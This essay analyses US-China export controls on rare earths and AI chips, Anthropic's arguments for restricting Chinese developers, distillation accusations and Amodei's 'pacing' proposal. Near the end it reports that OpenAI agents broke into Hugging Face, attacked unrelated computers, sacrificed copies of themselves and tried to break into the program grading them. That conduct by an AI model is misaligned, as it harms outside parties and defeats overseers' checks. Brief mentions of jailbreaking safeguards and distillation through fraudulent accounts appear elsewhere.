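Sputtering targets are the most direct link between rare earths and chips. A target is a piece of very pure metal or alloy inside a vacuum chamber. Charged particles knock atoms off it, and the atoms settle on a silicon wafer as a thin film. Under the notice, a Japanese company that made a target from Chinese yttrium would have needed Beijing's permission to ship it to a chip factory in South Korea. Chipmaking machines also use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position wafers.

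MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences to foreign military users, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would judge some applications case by case, including those for items used to make advanced memory chips or logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller. The 14-nanometre threshold closely matches the one the US Bureau of Industry and Security set for Chinese factories in 2022. MOFCOM would also review case by case any application for research on AI "with potential military uses", which could cover almost any advanced AI. American AI developers sell to the Pentagon, so a Chinese official could argue, as American officials do about Chinese companies, that their civilian and military work are inseparable.

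The notice gave "national security and national interests" as its ground, and did not mention retaliation.

### What happened to the suspension

President Trump responded by threatening 100% tariffs, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. On 7 November 2025 China suspended Notice 61 and five related measures for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States in turn agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the American blacklist to foreign subsidiaries half owned by companies already on it. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips and germanium in infrared optics, though none of the three is a rare earth.

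China extended both suspensions, which were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November it extended the suspension of the rare-earth measures to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. Between the two extensions, the United States published its rule on renting chips abroad, and MOFCOM threatened countermeasures.

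China suspended the provisions of Notice 61 on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they have never been in force. But Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* notes that the April licensing of seven metals continued after the suspension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China also still prohibits mineral exports to American military users. China therefore kept the restriction that best fits its security argument and suspended the one that would have burdened everybody else.

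### How each government describes the other's controls

In posts quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Trump Imposes a 100% Tariff on China Over Rare Earth Minerals*, Trump called China's measures "absolutely unheard of in International Trade" and complained that they covered some products "not even made by" China. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the measures a "global supply chain power grab" and economic coercion of every country. Bessent described the dispute as "China versus the world".

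The measures had an obvious precedent, as the Bureau had claimed authority since 2022 over advanced chips made in Taiwan with American software or equipment. In a statement carried by CGTN (2025), China accused Washington of applying a "double standard". It pointed out that the American control list has over 3,000 items and China's about 900, and that American rules on foreign goods can apply at a threshold of zero. The first comparison is weak, because one entry might cover an obscure instrument and another might cover all the world's AI chips. The second is better, since American officials had presented a 0.1% threshold as absurdly low.

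A year later, China was the one objecting. Its Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American rule on rented chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Bureau said it wanted to promote American technology for legitimate commerce while keeping sensitive computing from uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Two weeks later, MOFCOM announced controls on legged robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that MOFCOM said the robots had military uses, officials would approve compliant applications, and such controls were "common international practice".

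### Which differences hold up

Washington's best objection is that China's controls affect a wider range of products. AI chips are a small group of expensive products that go mostly to data centres. Rare-earth magnets go into cars and household appliances, so slow licensing can stop civilian factories. As evidence, Greer said in a press conference transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay* that China had lacked the staff to process thousands of applications under its earlier magnet controls, and that trade took months to recover. MOFCOM promised to approve most civilian applications, but it had not shown that it could do so quickly.

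Greer also exaggerated when he said that a smartphone made in Korea might need Beijing's approval before its maker could sell it in Australia, because of the chips inside. The threshold is 0.1 percent of a product's value, so a $27,000 Nvidia H200 would have to contain $27 worth of the listed metals, and a sputtered film thousands of times thinner than a hair contains far less. Products with large magnets might have met the threshold, and chip factories would have needed permits for some of their supplies. China's controls are broader than America's, but the difference is one of degree, and the Biden administration's plan to ration chips to most of the world narrows it further.

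The purposes differ less than American officials suggest. Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая*, citing Bloomberg, reports that American defence contractors warned they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines without Chinese minerals. The Pentagon has told them it will still grant some exemptions from the stricter limits on these materials that start in January 2027. China therefore has a more direct military reason to refuse minerals to an American missile maker than the United States has to refuse chips to a Chinese retailer. The American case is stronger where the danger lies in AI itself, because developers train models on chips, while rare-earth magnets are several steps removed from that training.

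China suspended the measures as part of a trade deal, which counts against its security argument. A government that believed certain exports endangered it would not normally resume them in exchange for lower tariffs. The same objection applies to the United States, which delayed the Affiliates Rule in the same deal and allows H200 sales to China for a fee.

China's defenders can argue that the United States imposed controls first. China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, after the first American chip controls. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, just after President Biden had widened those controls, and issued Notice 61 ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Retaliation is easier to excuse than an unprovoked attack, but China gave a different justification in the notice. Retaliation against the United States also doesn't justify burdening a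 Korean carmaker whose government had done nothing to China. And if the military danger was real, acting first does not show that the United States was wrong.

The two governments also differ in character, and someone may reasonably trust one that answers to courts and voters with powers they would deny to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the only difference that clearly favours Washington, but it doesn't support what Trump and Greer said, because they objected to the method of requiring foreigners to get permission before selling their own products to other foreigners. A Malaysian data centre operator, who cannot vote in American elections, could make the same objection to the American rule on rented chips.

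### Why Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips

The Chinese government protested against American limits on chip sales while also limiting its own companies' purchases of American chips. It effectively blocked purchases of Nvidia's H20 from around August 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales again. When the Trump administration formally approved sales of the H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. They also told customs agents not to let it into the country. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* quotes a person briefed on the instructions, who called them "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons. By then, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion.

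China probably limits purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), officials had considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a quota of domestic chips too. They also reportedly intended to keep the H200 away from the Chinese military and state-owned companies because of security concerns about the chip. The US government didn't want the Chinese military to have it either. Yet a US-blacklisted university with close ties to the army bought some in October 2026, according to procurement records described in ChinaTechNews.com's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

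Beijing relented somewhat in July 2026. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the Chinese government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of American chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts thought the aim was to ease a shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while domestic manufacturers caught up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, equivalent to about 90,000 H200s at January's price. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping the chips but, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026), did not explain why.

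Whether American controls deprive China of something it wants depends on whether "China" means its AI developers or its government. The developers plainly want the chips. They have ordered them, and the Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The government wants those developers to succeed, but it also wants customers for Huawei and an AI industry that foreign officials cannot shut down. In early 2026, Beijing seems to have limited Chinese purchases of the H200 more tightly than Washington did.

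American controls may still have harmed China. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Washington still refused to license the more advanced Blackwell line. The partial reversal in July also suggests that the shortage was hurting. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought that Beijing was holding out for bigger concessions. If so, its refusals are a poor measure of how much it wanted the chips.

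China's refusals to buy American chips weaken Jensen Huang's argument that selling them would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Beijing limited the purchases largely to avoid that reliance. American policy had given it good reason to, since no company could sensibly plan years of work around American chips after Washington's reversals over the H20.

### China's case against technology controls

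Chinese officials usually object that the United States "overstretches" national security to hold back a competitor. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), Guo said that the November 2026 rule "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", and MOFCOM promised to defend the country's "development interests". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states the general principle that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain.

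The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, and that American policymakers focus on a speculative danger and ignore what AI could do for health care and climate science in China. If AI becomes as widely useful as electricity, denying a country the means to build it would hold back its whole society.

However, a right to develop AI does not obviously include a right to buy a particular company's chips, and a country can usually decline to sell. China's argument is stronger against rules that stop third countries from selling, which Guo was complaining about, but China's own Notice 61 would have done the same thing. China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which makes it awkward for China to oppose monopoly on principle. Trump openly claimed monopoly power for America, writing in October 2025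 that it had "stronger monopoly positions than China", according to Shafaq News' *Trump* (2025).

### Trade bargaining and the security dilemma

The controls look mostly like bargaining. Both governments suspended measures in exchange for concessions and set expiry dates close to the end of their tariff truce. States that feared for their survival would probably find such measures harder to trade. After the November 2026 rule, Beijing kept its side of the truce and waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure on chips went further.

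The American controls are also a poor example of a security dilemma, because they were not purely defensive. Sullivan had openly called for the largest possible lead, so Chinese officials did not have to misread American policy to conclude that the United States meant to hold them back.

The dilemma better describes what each country does to protect itself from the other's controls. China steers its companies towards domestic chips. After Notice 61, Bessent called for a strategic mineral reserve and government investment in American suppliers, and in July 2026 Trump ordered that from January the Pentagon grant exemptions for Chinese minerals only in rare cases. These measures are defensive, but they also reduce what each country would lose by cutting the other off. A trade deal can suspend an export control within days, but it would not undo the new mines and chip factories. The restraint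 that has sustained the truce depends partly on each country still needing what the other sells.

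## Anthropic's argument for keeping China behind

AI companies also ask governments to restrict their rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged the US government since early 2025 to tighten limits on the chips that Chinese developers can get. More recently, it has asked for penalties on those that train on Claude's answers. Anthropic competes with these developers, so critics suspect it wants protection from competition. Its argument could still be right, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained it in enough detail to check.

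### Five premises

In December 2024 and January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. It reported that V3 had cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that the releases made the controls more important than ever. His argument has five main premises:

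1. Training with more compute produces better models.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. China can't make that many advanced chips, so well-enforced export controls can keep it from having them.
4. If both countries had such AI, China might well pull ahead militarily.
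5. If only the United States and its allies had it, their temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei also assumes that an American lead would be better for the world than a Chinese one, because the Chinese government is authoritarian, has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. Without this assumption, the other premises are only a prediction about who will be ahead.

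### The reply to DeepSeek

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to twelve months before he wrote. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, the trend would have made an equally good model three or four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, which would account for another factor of two. V3 could therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet and still fit the trend. Eight times V3's $6 million is $48 million, which is consistent with his description of Sonnet's cost.

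The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought that number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

He then argued that if a new method halves the cost of a model, developers spend the same money on a better one. American and Chinese companies would both apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions, and whoever had more chips would still be ahead. This is a good answer to the claim that cheaper training makes chips unimportant. It also partly answers Brookings, since Americans can use the efficient methods that Chinese engineers publish.

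But the same trend limits how long the controls can work. If costs fall fourfold a year, an ability that takes a million chips in 2027 will take 250,000 in 2028 and about 60,000 in 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Controls would slow this decline somewhat for China, because part of the saving comes from newer chips that it couldn't buy. Amodei himself said in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible.

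One of Amodei's predictions has held up poorly. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Amodei thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because this kind of training was new and still cheap. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true". In 2026, however, Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic says Chinese developers kept up by smuggling chips, renting others abroad and distilling American models.

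That may be correct, but it makes the case for controls hard to test, because a lag in Chinese models would be taken as evidence that the controls work, and the lack of one as evidence that they need tightening. The new American rule on rented chips should provide a better test. Moonshot expects to release major models much less often without overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese developers lose that compute and still keep pace, Anthropic's explanation will look much weaker.

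### How the other premises have fared

Few dispute that more compute helps, and Chinese developers complain of a shortage. Anthropic expected "transformative" AI by 2028 in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). That forecast may have been slightly early.

Amodei was right that China couldn't make enough advanced chips, but he underestimated how many it could get from abroad. He thought it possible to hide $1 billion of trade but hard to hide $10 billion, and he doubted that smugglers could move a million chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much power restricted chips in China draw suggests that smugglers have moved about a million. He also called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could prevent China from getting millions of chips, but in early 2026 the Chinese government was itself doing much to keep them out. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) cites Commerce Secretary Howard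 Lutnick telling the Senate that China had bought none of the chips that Washington had newly allowed.

Amodei thought parity would favour China because its government could direct more talent and money to military uses and the country had a larger industrial base. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that China's manufacturing and defence industry was more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. China could therefore probably build more of whatever weapons AI helped it design. It would not necessarily dominate, because the United States has a larger military budget and more allies, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The figures also suggest that a lead in AI may be worth less to the United States than Amodei supposes, if American factories can't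 build what the AI designs.

Anthropic's best example of military danger is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a strong argument for staying ahead, but perhaps not very far ahead. A lead of several months, which American companies already had, gives defenders some time to repair the most important flaws.

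### Whether a temporary lead would last

The premise about a lasting lead raises the stakes most, and Amodei hedged it more than the others, calling it "at least the possibility". A lead could last because, as AI does more of the work of AI research, a country two years behind in AI models is also two years behind in its research tools.

This doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. A rival that follows the same path two years later stays two years behind, although two years of progress may come to mean far more than it does today. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use those two years to stop the rival from following, perhaps by gaining enough military power to dictate terms. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan was not to "crush our adversaries" and that he hoped to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. A Chinese official who reads about a "commanding and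 long-lasting lead" can't be sure that this is the plan.

The leader would also have to keep others from stealing its models. Amodei said that protecting them from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging". A thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it harder to develop the next one. Chip controls would still help after a theft, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies.

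In the same interview, Amodei gave a second reason to want a lead. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could take the time to be careful, and American opponents of safety laws would be right that China would "jump ahead". With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. He argued that holding China back was better than simply going faster, because going faster leaves less time for caution. This suggests how a restrictor could use the time it gains, but nothing in the controls he supported would require American companies, including his own, to spend those six months on safety.

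### Military dominance and the benefits of AI

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei wrote that his goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that he did not want to deny it the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life.

Chip controls can't restrict military uses of AI without also restricting civilian ones, because the same chips serve both. Testimony published by American Compass, a think tank that supports the controls, treats a country's total compute as a source of both economic and military strength. Amodei also wanted to ban Nvidia's H20, although that chip is good at running finished models, which is how hospitals and laboratories get most of the benefit of AI.

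He suggested a better-targeted approach in the ChinaTalk interview. American companies could keep powerful models on their own computers and sell Chinese customers access for work on cancer drugs or energy, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. That would fit the footnote well. But Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere with majority owners based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry.

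Anthropic can reply that it can't rely on blocking harmful requests, since Chinese state hackers got past Claude's safeguards in 2025. If so, it can't share the benefits of AI with China while withholding the military uses, and the limit in the footnote has little practical effect.

Anthropic's public statements have since moved further from that limit. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest (2026). He later repeated the comparison to Axios and said that cutting off supply would give "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers, as Finviz reported. The comparison shows how serious he thinks the danger is, but it leaves out the benefits of chips, such as helping to cure diseases, which made the footnote necessary.

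In the Senate, Chhabra recommended policies to maintain "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. He wanted this lead both in AI itself and in its scientific, technological and manufacturing applications, which include many of the benefits that Amodei had said China should share.

### The Senate testimony and the paper on 2028

Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on 2 December 2025. His main point was that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He asked the government to refuse sales of H200-class chips, work with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. President Trump allowed H200 sales later that month. The request about rentals was a change for Anthropic. In February 2025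 Amodei had said that rentals concerned him less than sales because a supplier can cut off a rented chip at once, though he thought large-scale rentals would eventually have to stop.

In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the one it favours, the US government has closed the remaining gaps in the controls and curbed distillation. American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months, and Chinese AI companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the other, the government has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster than its rivals do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

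The paper's estimates of compute come from other people's research. According to one analysis, Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei's share can fall while its output rises because Nvidia is growing faster. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chhabra's earlier testimony for Anthropic that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably made in about a hundred times the quantity. Together, those two estimates imply a gap of roughly 400 to one, while 4% implies 25 to one. The comparisons cover slightly different companies and years, but that is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. Even the smaller gap supports Anthropic's point that China can't yet supply itself.

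The paper also cites a study that estimates the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. If costs fall fourfold a year, as in Amodei's trend, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute needs roughly 21 months to reach the leader's current level, or roughly 14 months if its compute also doubles every year. Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is therefore reasonable for a gap of that size.

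However, according to Epoch AI's figures, the gap in owned chips was already at least that large at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic described the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". Smuggling, rentals and distillation may have made up for most of the difference, as Anthropic believes, or compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks.

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful about safety than the American developers asking to restrict them, which would be a relevant difference. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre used a common method of getting around safeguards and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Such results are a good reason to require safety tests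 but a weaker reason to withhold chips, since having fewer chips doesn't make a developer more careful.

In the paper, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead described an ongoing contest for advantage. That description is probably more accurate, but it leaves the restrictions without a natural end date. The paper's preferred scenario also did not include anything like the six months for safety that Amodei had suggested in 2025. In that scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules while American companies keep releasing much stronger models. Amodei has since called for slowing down as well as staying ahead.

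### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of wrongdoing, which would be a reason to act against them even if there were no race. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1%.

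According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is valuable for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude draft harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

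The false accounts are the clearest wrong here. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method that developers use on their own models. It objected to competitors distilling its models in breach of its terms of service and its ban on Chinese users. In the May paper, Anthropic called the practice "systematic industrial espionage", but also suggested that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which implies some doubt about whether they already are.

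The US government soon took up the complaint. In April 2026 the president's chief science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities mainly based in China of deliberate, "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised in a memorandum, reported by PBS (2026), that the government would work with American companies to identify it. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

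Stronger support for Anthropic came in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory, described in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February post, and listed the American models that each had targeted. By then, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek's famous training cost figure left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. This weakens Amodei's reply to DeepSeek a little, because he had accepted the company's own account of how it trained V3. The agencies also said that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

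American officials disagree about how much distillation achieves. The agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Kratsios had written that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. Both statements could be true, but the weaker the distilled models are, the less of China's progress distillation can explain.

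China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where the officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month, but the US government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

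*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but officials delayed the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The delay is odd because the government restricts chips for every company in China on the grounds that it can't tell which ones help the army, yet it believes DeepSeek does.

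Distillation is a poor reason to restrict chips across a whole country. Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. But they also limit Chinese companies that have never opened a false account, and they give developers who are short of compute more reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Narrower remedies include sanctions on the six companies and better technical defences. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced some such defences in October, including a restriction on editing the earlier part of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning.

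### The objection about copyright

Anthropic and its American competitors trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic's position is especially awkward because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

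Defenders of American developers can argue that opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive, unlike reading a public web page. The difference is real, but it doesn't excuse the pirated books. They can also argue that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from, whereas a language model doesn't replace a novel. Many writers and illustrators would disagree, because they believe AI is taking their work.

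Distillation is also hard to describe as theft of intellectual property. American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author, so Claude's answers may not be copyrighted. It is more accurate to call the wrong breach of contract, fraud or perhaps misuse of trade secrets.

The best reply to the copyright objection is that Anthropic's treatment of authors bears on its standing to complain, but not on whether distilled models are dangerous. Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, and that governments could use them for cyberattacks and surveillance. If that is true, a government could act on the danger without agreeing that Anthropic was wronged.

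### Open-weight models after Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 set off a dispute in the United States about open-weight models. The Trump administration considered acting against them, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI held back at first and then signed, but Anthropic did not. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to defend its business of selling access to closed models.

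Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on Chinese models would stop law-abiding American businesses from using them, but that those businesses were not the threat. He rejected the letter's claim that open-weight models necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

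This fits what Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025, that a model's power mattered far more than whether its weights were public. The proposed safety tests would also bind Anthropic, which counts in their favor when judging whether a restrictor would accept its own rule. But the measures on chips and distillation would fall mainly on Chinese developers. If they worked, there would be fewer powerful Chinese open-weight models to ban, and American businesses would lose some of the cheap models that Amodei says they should be free to use.

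### The charge of commercial motive

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Weaker Chinese developers would put less pressure on its prices, and every Nvidia chip that doesn't go to China is available to somebody else, possibly Anthropic. Chhabra told the Senate that American AI should not help Chinese platforms and applications build global market share. He presented this as a national goal, but it would also serve the commercial interests of an American AI company.

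However, Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest. If so, Anthropic had little immediate need for protection from Chinese competitors, although he said this before Kimi K3 appeared. He also opposed a ban on open-weight models, while acknowledging that a ban would have shielded his company from competition.

Anthropic also turned away paying customers when it barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Chhabra said the ban put national security ahead of near-term profit and that, to his knowledge, no other leading developer had done the same. He gave no figure for the lost revenue, so the size of the sacrifice is hard to judge from his testimony. The ban has some commercial value because it makes it harder for competitors to distil Claude, but it is still better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than a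 policy that costs nothing.

A commercial motive wouldn't make the argument wrong. Nvidia has at least as strong an interest in selling chips to China, and comparing the two companies' incentives can't settle the dispute. Anthropic's interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. They can compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, but they can't examine the account records that led Anthropic to Moonshot's staff or measure how much Claude's answers improved a Chinese model. The September advisory supports Anthropic on who was responsible, although it comes from a government that also wants to keep China behind.

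## Anthropic's proposal to slow down and widen the American lead

In September 2026 Amodei asked American AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He still demanded tighter limits on China, and added the argument that the further behind China is, the more time American companies can spend on safety without losing their lead. He had suggested something similar in 2025, but had proposed nothing that would make American companies spend the extra time on safety.

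### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive or hack, so researchers could learn little from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models can do all of these things. He thought another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

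Amodei wanted to start now because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

An incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, also alarmed Amodei. Over the summer a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more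 capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

That forecast is Amodei's guess, but the misbehaviour is well documented. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Anthropic can therefore cite a harm that has already begun, which few others seeking to restrict rivals can do.

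### Three steps and a set of restrictions

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Developers would keep training models, but would improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company, one that builds the most capable models, would give outsiders such as METR roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Amodei considered this the key step because it would let others verify a promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors.

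Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

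Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he called for withholding advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since backed three bills, including the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks that Nvidia opposes. The government had already met another of Anthropic's requests with its November rule on rented chips.

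### A lead as a budget of time

Amodei linked slowing down to widening the American lead in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. So if Chinese developers are seven months behind, American ones can delay by up to seven months without being overtaken, and every month that restrictions add to the gap allows another month of safety work.

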